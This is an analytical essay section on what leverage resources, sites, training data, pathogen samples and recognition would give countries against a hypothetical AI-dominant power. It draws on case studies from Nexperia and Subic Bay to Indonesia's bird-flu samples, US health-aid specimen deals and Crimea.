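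A chip factory is a poor target for seizure. It relies on a constant supply of parts, chemicals and engineers from several countries, and in 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. An AI-dominant power that had learned to build the machines itself would not need to seize a factory. Building them mostly takes expertise and precise manufacturing, which AI and robots might supply.

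Even simple chips can be a chokepoint. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap chips for cars. China blocked exports from the company's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of the chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended the takeover order on November 19, about seven weeks later. Packaging is the last and least difficult step in making these chips, but it gave China as much leverage in this case as its refineries give it over metals.

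*Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2023 export data to measure how widely production of 103 types of goods is spread across countries. The World Trade Organization classes these goods, from chips to cooling equipment, as enabling AI. The paper counts a country as specialized in a good if that good makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports.

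| Economy | Goods it specializes in | Remaining goods | Score for potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 66 | 37 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 64 | 39 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 61 | 42 | 3.4 |
| United States | 53 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 51 | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 40 | 63 | 0.8 |
| Italy | 35 | 68 | 3.4 |

The potential score measures how closely the goods a country doesn't yet specialize in resemble its existing exports, and by this measure China seems best placed to fill its gaps. But the score has a weak record as a forecast. Although countries with higher potential around 2010 later raised the share of such goods in their exports, Moon and colleagues could not show that they went on to specialize in more of them.

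The United States specializes in about half of the goods, so an American-led AI-dominant power would start out needing to import or replace many of the others. The five largest exporters sold 55 percent of the total, and a coalition of Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea would cover many of the American gaps. But these counts reveal little about chokepoints, because customs codes put ASML's unique machines in the same category as much more ordinary ones and include some goods that have nothing to do with AI. Moon and colleagues also leave out software and access to computing power, in which the United States is strongest.

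### Bases and Greenland

Governments have refused or expelled American forces many times, usually at little cost to the United States.

| Host | What it refused | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1966 | Gave foreign troops a year to leave | Moved them, mainly to West Germany and Britain |
| Western Europe, 1973 | Use of bases to resupply Israel | Flew through the Azores, which belong to Portugal |
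| Philippines, 1991 | A new lease on the naval base at Subic Bay | Left by November 1992 and moved the work to Japan, Guam and Singapore |
| Turkey, 2003 | Passage for some 62,000 troops into Iraq | Invaded from Kuwait |
| Uzbekistan, 2005 | Ordered US forces out within 180 days | Used bases in Kyrgyzstan and Afghanistan |
| Niger, 2024 | Ended the agreement covering about 1,000 troops | Left within six months and looked for hosts on the West African coast |

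The 1973 refusal is the only effect of the oil weapon that Licklider thinks might have gone beyond rhetoric. It failed because one country, Portugal, gave in to American pressure and let the planes refuel. Hosts would have much more leverage if they acted together, but in every case in the table another government was willing to take the troops or let them pass.

The Philippine Senate rejected the Subic Bay treaty by 12 votes to 11, after a long campaign by Filipinos who saw the bases as a remnant of colonial rule. The Philippines gave up $203 million a year and tens of thousands of jobs, but it turned the base into a free port that eventually employed more people than the navy had. The United States also needed the base less by then, because the Cold War was ending and a volcano had just buried the nearby Clark Air Base in ash. In 1995 China occupied a reef that the Philippines claimed,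 and Manila later invited American troops back on a smaller scale.

Niger's military government, which took power in a 2023 coup, could do without the Americans because Russia was offering instructors and weapons. The United States gave up a drone base that had cost about $110 million to build, and with it much of its surveillance of armed Islamist groups in the region. Kyrgyzstan profited more from Russian interest. In 2009 it announced that it would close its American base, just as Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid, and then let the Americans stay for a rent of $60 million a year, up from $17 million. Like the Great Lakes nations, these governments did best when they had a second power to turn to.

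Greenland is a harder test because the stronger state, the United States, wanted to own the territory. Greenland is a self-governing part of Denmark with about 57,000 people. A 1951 treaty already lets the United States run bases there, and it had more than a dozen during the Cold War, so taking the island would add little military value. Trump still refused during 2025 to rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 he threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries that had backed Denmark. The European Union prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and share prices fell. Within days Trump ruled out force, dropped his tariff threat and announced the outline of a deal with the head of NATO.

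Greenlanders had almost nothing to withhold that the United States could not have quickly taken. They relied on Denmark, on Europe's value as a trading partner, and on American politicians and voters who opposed seizing an ally's land. An AI-dominant power would have less to fear from European tariffs, so a future territory in Greenland's position would need to rely more on a protector like Denmark, on opposition within the stronger country, and on the treaty continuing to give that country what it wants.

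### The competition to host data centers

AI companies need sites with a lot of electricity, and governments compete to provide them. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Other governments offer cheap land, tax breaks or quick permits. A data center can work almost anywhere with power and a fast connection, so a host that asks for too much loses the project to another. Ireland's data centers used 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator in effect stopped approving new ones around Dublin for several years, so developers built elsewhere.

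A host country's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has built there. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A mining company can threaten to go elsewhere until it has dug the mine, but afterward the government can raise taxes because the company can't move the mine. The same should apply to a data center, but only for a few years, because its chips age quickly and the host depends on the owner for new ones. The owner can also move the computing work to another site within hours. If the host seizes the chips, the American government can refuse to license the export of any more.

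Demand for foreign sites could still grow a lot if automation led the AI-dominant power to want more electricity than its own land could supply or its voters would accept. Sunny, empty countries near good cable routes would benefit, though many places fit that description.

### The five tests and who gains

The table gives rough answers to the five tests for each of these resources, as things stood in 2026.

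| Test | Ore | Refining | Chip machines and factories | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much is it needed? | Varies by metal, and rises with growth | A lot, within months | A lot for new AI chips, little for running old ones | Some, mostly for reach and power |
| Can it be seized? | Yes, if the attacker can hold the land | Partly, since staff may leave | Hardly | Yes |
| How fast can it be replaced? | 10 years or more | About 4 or 5 years | 5 to 10 years | Weeks to a year |
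| Who can withhold it? | Governments and armed groups | Mostly the Chinese state | A few companies and their governments | Governments, sometimes courts |
| Can holders act together? | Rarely for long | China has not needed to | They have not tried | Almost never |

Full automation would change seizure and replacement more than the other answers, and both changes would favor the stronger side. The last two rows would then matter less, since even a united group of holders can't bargain with something the other side can make in a year.

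Ordinary people appear in none of the cells, because nobody can withhold a refinery or an air base without controlling a government, a company or an army. How much ordinary people benefited depended on how far they could control those who held the leverage. In Kyrgyzstan, investigators linked the families of two successive presidents to lucrative contracts for supplying fuel to the American base, and crowds overthrew both presidents.

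Voters and courts have sometimes blocked or changed foreign companies' projects. In 2021 Greenlanders elected a government that banned uranium mining, which stopped one of the world's largest rare-earth projects. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, opposed a Google data center that would have used large amounts of groundwater during a drought. An environmental court partly reversed its permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. In both places people used their leverage to prevent harm, and it brought them little income.

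Botswana has done unusually well at turning a resource into public benefit. Its elected governments negotiated a growing share of the diamonds that the company De Beers mines there and spent much of the money on schools, roads and clinics. Among the poorest countries in the world in 1966, Botswana became a middle-income one. In 2025 De Beers agreed to raise the government's share from 25 percent to 30 and eventually to 50. By then factories, mostly in China and India, could grow a diamond in a few weeks for a small fraction of the price of a mined one. Demand for Botswana's stones fell so far that its economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2024.

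## Experiments and disputes over foreign training data

AI developers are trying to make training data artificially. If they succeed, an AI-dominant power will have less need for records of how people abroad speak, work and fall ill. Their chances of success vary by type of data. Developers use text and speech in many languages to teach models to communicate, and recordings of skilled physical work to teach robots to sew, cook or repair an engine. Medical records and biological samples help researchers predict diseases and design drugs. People who use an AI product also produce data, because their requests and corrections show the developer where the product fails, which may help a leading company stay ahead.

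### Models that learn from their own text

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) cites this forecast to explain why developers turned to synthetic data (data that models generate).

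In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a problem with synthetic data that they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

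When each model learns from the previous one's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences for the next. The first batch has a 37 percent chance of not containing the phrase, in which case no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that it has vanished is about 84 percent. The languages of small countries are rare in this sense, so text written by their speakers looked likely to stay valuable.

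Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that Shumailov's procedure threw away the old data in every round, which few developers would do. When they kept the human text and added each synthetic batch to it, the models stopped getting worse. They also calculated the error in a simple statistical model. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten rounds is ten times as large as after the first. If the batches accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The total never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the starting error.

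| Rounds | Error if each batch replaces the last | Error if all data are kept | Error with the same amount of new human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the same model, in which error falls in proportion to the amount of real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on an equal amount of natural data. By that definition, keeping the old text doesn't prevent collapse, because after ten rounds the error is still about fifteen times what new human data would have given. But a developer who loses access to foreign text still has a working model and only forgoes an improvement, so threatening to withhold text is much weaker than threatening to withhold fuel.

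*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a harsher result, in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and avoidable with enough real data. These findings mostly concern unchecked text, while newer experiments are closer to how developers work. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds fresh human text and a growing amount of synthetic text in every round, and counts the rounds until performance drops below a threshold. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates a large pool of examples, picks those that target the model's current weaknesses, and attaches verified answers before training on them. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), such remedies assume that a developer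 controls the process, knows which model wrote the text, or has correct labels. The leading AI companies usually control the process.

### Practice and rewriting

Answers are easiest to check in mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve problems by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and no human-written solutions. Its score on a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6 to more than 70 percent. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, also removed the human-written problems. A model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and the computer runs the code to check the answers. This raised a small model's average on several sets of mathematics problems from about 24 to 39 percent, although this training used only code.

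Both models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so these results show that a developer who has that text can make a great deal of progress without asking anyone for more, not that AI could have developed without it. This kind of practice helps less with manners, taste or local knowledge, because a computer can't easily check, for example, whether a Swahili proverb suits a funeral.

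Developers can also get more from text they already have. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in clearer and more varied forms. Models trained with the rewritten text learned up to 7.7 times as fast as models trained on ordinary web pages.

A partial boycott by people who write new text would do little damage. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to the amount of training text raised to the power −0.095. By that rule, losing a tenth of the text raises the error by 1 percent, and losing half raises it by 7 percent. The rule describes text that is broadly alike, so it offers little guidance on a language missing from the training data.

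### Small languages

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and almost none of it is online. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), by Seth Aycock and colleagues, found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and next to none from its grammatical explanations. Models therefore still needed sentences from speakers, but not very many.

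Isaac Caswell and colleagues at Google had professional translators produce *SMOL* (2025), a collection of 6.1 million tokens covering 124 languages with little text online. That is about 49,000 tokens per language, less than a short novel, yet training on it improved models' translations. A company can get that much text by paying a few translators, and many translators will have emigrated to richer countries. A government would have to stop all of them to withhold its language.

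Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, tried to keep control of Māori speech data. In 2018 about 2,500 volunteers recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku declined to sell the recordings because it wanted Māori to decide how people used them. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio that other people had put online, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected.

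### Recordings of skilled work

Robots have less training data than chatbots because people have never recorded their hand movements the way they have written down their thoughts. Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) and tested robots trained on them over 15,000 times. Success in an unfamiliar room depended mainly on how many different rooms and objects the robot had seen. Beyond a certain number of demonstrations in each room, more made little difference. Four people could collect enough data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed at a new task, such as folding a towel, about 90 percent of the time in rooms it had never seen.

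An AI-dominant power might therefore want recordings from kitchens and workshops in many countries, but it could find plenty of variety at home. Simulation can also supply some of the variety. In March 2025 the chip company Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, which it equated with 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Adding them to real recordings improved the performance of its GR00T N1 robot model by 40 percent over real recordings alone. Simulators are less reliable for cloth, liquids and delicate contact, where small errors in friction can spoil the training data.

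Real recordings are not very expensive either. In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week, which about 250 people could record by working 40 hours each. In a year, 5,000 people could record 10 million hours, so no country could ask much for letting its citizens do the recording. Those with rarer skills, such as a Japanese toolmaker or a shipyard, might ask for more, but only until the buyer had enough recordings.

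Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence, another American company, reported in 2025 that practice and occasional human correction had roughly doubled how quickly its robots did jobs such as assembling boxes and making espresso. A million robots working 20 hours a day would produce 20 million hours of experience daily. The need for foreign demonstrations would therefore be greatest during cognitive automation, when robots were still learning, and would mostly end with full automation.

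### Medical records

Hospital records are harder to invent because nobody knows what they will show until people fall ill. But a model can learn a good deal about one country from another's records. Artem Shmatko and colleagues tested this in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They trained a model on the histories of 400,000 British volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases, then applied it unchanged to 1.9 million Danes. Its predictions lost some accuracy but were still useful. They also trained a second model entirely on synthetic patient histories from the first, and it did only slightly worse.

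Britain and Denmark are similar, rich countries, and the loss would probably be larger for a country with malaria and few doctors. Researchers have built genetic risk scores mostly from Europeans' DNA, and the scores are several times less accurate for people of African descent. African data could also help patients elsewhere. A cholesterol treatment now sold worldwide owes much to rare gene variants that researchers found in Black Americans. Still, most of the harm from missing African records would fall on Africans, so an AI-dominant power would need the records mainly if it intended to treat African patients.

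### Indonesia's bird-flu viruses

New viruses are the strongest case for leverage from data, because developers usually need a sample of a virus or its genetic sequence to make a test or vaccine. Laboratories around the world have shared influenza viruses through a World Health Organization (WHO) network since 1952, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. In late 2006 Indonesia, which then had the worst outbreak of H5N1 bird flu among humans, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* says Indonesia was reportedly provoked by a vaccine that an Australian company had made from an Indonesian strain, and by attempts to patent modified H5N1 samples without the supplying countries' consent. WHO acknowledged those attempts. Indonesia objected that it gave its viruses away and then could not afford the products made from them.

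The refusal lasted most of 2007. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the dispute continued. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, vaccine makers that use the shared viruses must promise WHO some of their products in a pandemic, and companies pay half the network's running costs, about $28 million a year.

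Indonesia won this because health officials in rich countries feared that H5N1 would cause the next pandemic, and because other developing countries took its side. It could also refuse again the next year, since flu viruses mutate and old samples lose their use. The gain was narrow, though, because the framework covered only influenza viruses with pandemic potential and so gave poor countries no claim to vaccines against Covid-19. A different virus, H1N1, also caused the 2009 flu pandemic. Researchers first identified it in North America, where countries had their own samples and didn't need Indonesia's.

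A virus can cross a border before countries finish negotiating access to samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that Brazilian law slowed foreign researchers' access to Zika samples in 2016. Zika then reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where American government scientists got their samples. The United States has since set up a program that tests arriving travelers and wastewater from aircraft, which should shorten any such wait. Often researchers need only a virus's genetic sequence, not a sample. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later.

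Sharing data may also harm the country that shares it. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa.

### Negotiations over pathogen sharing

After Covid-19, governments tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, but they had not finished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), without which the treaty can't take effect. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by African governments. Samples and sequences would stay with the countries that supplied them or with hosts those countries chose. Users would register and accept terms before getting access, and manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their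 products in an emergency, half as donations and half at cost. A group of European governments made a rival proposal.

The September round produced no consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes delegates still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover. In November governments again committed to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States left WHO in 2025 and is not taking part.

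### American health aid in exchange for data

The United States has been making its own agreements instead. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, then the world's largest humanitarian donor, and began offering governments new health funding with conditions. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that signed between December 2025 and October 2026. At least eleven also signed separate agreements to share biological specimens.

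The journalist Emily Bass published the American template in *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*. A signatory must begin sending specimens and related data within five days of a request, and the US government may pass them on to as many as ten American organizations. If this material leads to a vaccine or drug, the signatory's access ranks behind America's domestic needs and depends on available funds. The agreement runs for 25 years. If a government ends it early, the United States may keep using the specimens and data already shared.

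Uganda accepted such terms in December 2025. Refusing would probably have cost it more than a billion dollars for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told the reporters: "If you don't take it, you're going to die." Public Citizen compared seven signed specimen agreements with the template and found that only Uganda, Nigeria and Mozambique had secured the right to be told who receives their samples. Uganda also won a promise of access to products in proportion to its needs. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that, of the five countries whose deals made funding conditional on sharing specimens, only Uganda was protected against a sudden cut-off for failing to share. Kenya and Tanzania signed health agreements but,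 according to their officials, no specimen agreements.

Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia rejected the American terms mainly because the United States demanded sensitive health data, according to *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026). *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that the five-year deal offered to Ghana would have required 25 years of citizens' health records. Its reporters work for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has reason to make American aid look bad, but they quote the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission describing very broad access. Zimbabwe lost its remaining American health funding at the end of September 2026, according to *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* (Mutsaka, 2026). The United States also announced that it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV program,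 though neither government publicly blamed the dispute, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026).

In October 2026 Zambia signed a five-year health deal under which the United States will contribute $1.52 billion, with the specimen and patient-data clauses removed (Zimba, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, 2026). *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026) reports that Zambia got better terms than its neighbors but still has to negotiate a separate minerals deal. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, which may explain why American officials were willing to drop the data clauses, but copper also exposed it to more pressure. Human Rights Watch describes a leaked American memo which argued that negotiators "needed to threaten or actually withdraw assistance" to make progress. A leaked draft made the health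 deal depend on a separate compact, which reportedly dealt with minerals. Zambia's health minister denied that any draft had mentioned minerals.

Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement in December 2025 after lawsuits challenged its constitutionality. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in October 2026 while the case continues, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). The judges reasoned that the suspension could irreparably harm patients who depended on the program for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment. In each of these disputes, the recipient needed the medicine far more urgently than the United States needed the data, the same imbalance Hirschman described in trade.

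### What holders of data can still withhold

A data set has to be delivered only once, unlike copper, which a buyer needs continually. The buyer can copy the data for almost nothing, and the seller can't verify that the buyer has deleted it. Even a buyer who did delete it could keep a model trained on it. In Emerson's terms, the buyer's dependence on the seller for that data ends once it arrives. Selling the data is difficult in the first place because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it.

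Data are also easier to seize than mines. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken personnel records and background checks covering more than 21 million people. An AI-dominant power with much better hackers could take another country's hospital records without sending soldiers, and the owner might never find out.

Once holders have shared their data, a later refusal matters only if new data keep arriving or the facts keep changing. Spoken Swahili changes so slowly that recordings from 2026 would still be useful in 2046. Crop conditions and prices change within weeks, though satellites can track some of these changes. Local loyalties can change as quickly, and an occupying army might want informants to report on them. A new virus creates a great need for data that nobody could have collected beforehand, but the holders' leverage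 may last only until the virus spreads.

People's use of AI products continuously generates data, and governments have interrupted this flow with some success. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts at the request of its Irish regulator, then went ahead in May 2025 with a way to opt out. Both governments and companies wanted the services to continue, and Italy did not depend on ChatGPT for anything vital. A country that ran its hospitals on foreign AI would find it much harder to cut off the service.

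A user who opts out protects some privacy but has no bargaining power, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need any one person's data. Data workers, who label images, correct chatbots or film their own hands for robot companies, can strike, but their employers can move. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly closed to workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Kenyan moderators of social media and AI training data had voted to form a union in 2023, but a national union can't stop a company from hiring in another country.

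Governments therefore hold most of the power to refuse, and they can use it with or against their citizens' wishes. Ugandan patients did not negotiate the terms on which American officials may see their records. Governments can bargain before they hand over data, as the African proposal for pathogens would require, or keep the data at home and let foreigners analyze them there. UK Biobank, which holds the health data of half a million British volunteers, now makes most researchers work on its online platform instead of downloading the records. This lets it cut off a user who breaks the rules, although it can't take back what the user has already learned.

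## Surveys and diplomatic records on legitimacy and recognition

An AI-dominant power could copy another country's hospital records without permission, but it would have that country's approval only if people there chose to give it. Governments want approval from abroad for at least three reasons. People need less policing if they believe a ruler has a right to be obeyed, a belief political scientists call legitimacy. Other governments can grant recognition, the formal acceptance of a government, a border or a legal title. Leaders may also enjoy being admired.

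### How much willing obedience saves

The political scientist Ian Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, gives the usual argument for why ruling by consent takes fewer resources than ruling by force. In his account, people obey because they fear punishment, expect to gain from obeying, or think they ought to. Ruling by fear takes a great deal of surveillance, and people disobey when nobody is watching. Each use of force also breeds resentment, which makes people less likely to obey voluntarily the next time. Fear works especially badly for tasks that need creativity or enthusiasm. Legitimacy takes more resources than coercion at first but reduces the enforcement needed later, so regimes that rest on force tend either to collapse or to acquire some legitimacy.

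Hurd admits that legitimacy is hard to detect, because obedience looks the same whatever the reason for it and leaders have an incentive to misrepresent their motives. How much legitimacy reduces the need for coercion is therefore uncertain.

Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, applies a similar idea to relations between states. He describes authority as an exchange in which a dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack, and weaker states comply with its demands. These states spend less on their own defense, trade more, and more often follow the dominant state into war, although many contribute few or no resources. Their backing also makes it easier to punish a state that breaks the rules. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States turned the operation into a multilateral mission under a Brazilian commander within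 weeks. The Latin American contingent never reached 14 percent of the size of the American one.

Lake measures American authority over a country's security partly by the number of US troops there per inhabitant, and partly by whether the country has allies that the United States does not share. A country could score high because it accepts American leadership or because it has no alternative. Panama had the highest score in 1995, about five years after the United States invaded and removed its ruler. Lake reasons that a country that doesn't look for other allies probably regards American influence as legitimate, but such a country may just think that looking would be dangerous.

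Automation could reduce the amount a government saves through legitimacy. Suppose a government wants a tax of $100 from each of a million people and fines evaders $500. If nobody feels a duty to pay, people will pay only when the chance of getting caught is at least one in five, so the government must inspect 200,000 people a year. At $50 an inspection, that costs $10 million. If 95 percent of people would pay unprompted, the government can stop inspecting and lose only $5 million from the rest, so legitimacy saves it $5 million a year. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of an inspection to 50 cents. Inspecting 200,000 people would then cost only $100,000, so the government would do it whatever people thought of the tax, and legitimacy would save it nothing.

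Surveillance used to take a lot of labor. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Software could now do most of the listening and reading. But the Stasi knew a good deal about the protests that autumn, and the regime still fell because the government would not use mass violence against the crowds.

During cognitive automation, a government could watch almost everyone but would still need people to make arrests. Under full automation, robots could make the arrests. Hurd's point about enthusiasm would also matter less, since a ruler whose machines do the creative work doesn't need much effort from its subjects.

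Legitimacy would probably still save the dominant power some enforcement effort. Willing subjects warn the authorities about plots that surveillance misses, and resentful ones may join those plots. Legitimacy might also become easier to obtain. If weaker states comply in return for order and protection, as Lake argues, a very rich power could easily provide both. It might find this easier than suppressing people, even if suppression took little effort.

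An AI-dominant power might also need the consent of only a few people in each country. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes how the United States has worked through allied groups in the Caribbean, Western Europe and the Middle East that adopt the policies it prefers in return for its support. This closely resembles the first bargain Robinson describes, between a ruler and local notables. Those notables also had to keep their own followers, which limited what the ruler could ask of them. If the dominant power's machines protected the allied group, the group would need fewer followers.

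### What non-recognition has cost

Manchukuo was an early test of what governments can achieve by refusing recognition. Japanese troops seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, in September 1931, and the next year Japan declared it the independent state of Manchukuo. In February 1933 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, called on its members not to recognize the new state. According to Hansard (1933), a League committee then advised that Manchukuo could not join general international conventions, that governments should not accept its passports, and that exchanges should not officially quote its currency. It said members could also warn their citizens about the risks of taking jobs or concessions there. Otago Daily Times' *No Recognition* (1933) reported that the League also asked its members and the United States not to recognize Manchukuo's stamps.

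Stamps soon caused difficulties, because mail crossed Manchuria by rail and somebody had to pay for carrying it. Hansard (1934) records that Britain asked the League how far it could deal with the Manchurian post office without implying recognition. The US State Department wanted other countries to avoid any dealings that could be taken as recognition. This was easy for the United States because it sent no mail through Manchuria. The League committee eventually allowed post offices to deal with one another, on the theory that such dealings were not relations between governments.

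Japan left the League of Nations rather than give up Manchukuo, and held it until 1945. Japanese investors supplied much of the capital that others might have withheld. Italy recognized Manchukuo in 1937 and Germany in 1938. When Manchukuo set up an oil monopoly that pushed out American and British companies, Japan told the American and British governments to complain to Manchukuo, which neither recognized.

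Lack of recognition has hurt Northern Cyprus more. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state in 1983. Only Turkey has recognized it. Flights from elsewhere have to stop in Turkey first. In 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that member countries could not accept the territory's own export certificates, so its citrus growers lost their favorable access to the European market. Buying property there is legally risky. A British couple, the Orams, built a holiday home on land that belonged to a displaced Greek Cypriot, and in 2010 an English court enforced a Cypriot judgment ordering them to demolish it. Turkey has covered part of the territory's budget and kept tens of thousands of troops there.

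Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. In the UN General Assembly, 100 states voted for a resolution rejecting the referendum that Russia used to justify the annexation, 11 voted against it and 58 abstained. The United States and the European Union banned most trade with Crimea and investment in it, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving it. Even Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, stayed out until 2023. Russia built a bridge to the peninsula for about $3.7 billion and heavily subsidized the local government. In 2023 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, $5 billion for seizing its property in Crimea. Naftogaz has asked courts in other countries to freeze Russian assets so that it can collect the money.

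In all three cases the occupier accepted the consequences and stayed, so non-recognition has been a poor way to reverse a conquest. The cases provide little evidence about how well it prevents one, because governments leave few records of conquests they decided against. Recognition still has some value to an occupier. In April 2025 Reuters published an American peace proposal that offered Russia formal US recognition of its control of Crimea.

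The damage came mostly through markets, courts and banks that other countries controlled and the occupier or its clients wanted to use. An AI-dominant power could ship copper home from an annexed territory, then refine and use it there, and no foreign court would have a chance to rule on who owned it. Its own companies might still hesitate to invest if they expected a later government to return the land. A power that kept selling goods and holding property abroad would be more exposed, as Russia is.

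Acceptance by other governments may matter more before a power becomes dominant than after. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a de facto world government. It recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the AI model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. Forethought argues that once the project had a decisive lead, it would be up to the project whether to give power back.

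### Turkey's vote and public approval of war

In 2003, Turkey turned away American troops who were meant to open a northern front against Iraq. The United States had offered around $6 billion in grants, as well as loans. Polls found that roughly nine in ten Turks opposed the war. The Turkish constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops in cases that international law considers legitimate, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer held that this required a further UN resolution. On March 1, 264 deputies voted for the American request, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, leaving the motion three votes short of a majority of those present.

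Baghdad fell on April 9 anyway. The American division that was supposed to cross Turkey had to send its equipment, which was on ships offshore, around to Kuwait, so it missed the invasion. Two years later Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that with a northern front, the United States would have captured or killed more of the fighters who joined the insurgency. That may be true, but he had an interest in blaming somebody else for the insurgency. Turkey forced the United States to change its plan but did not stop the war, and it lost the grants.

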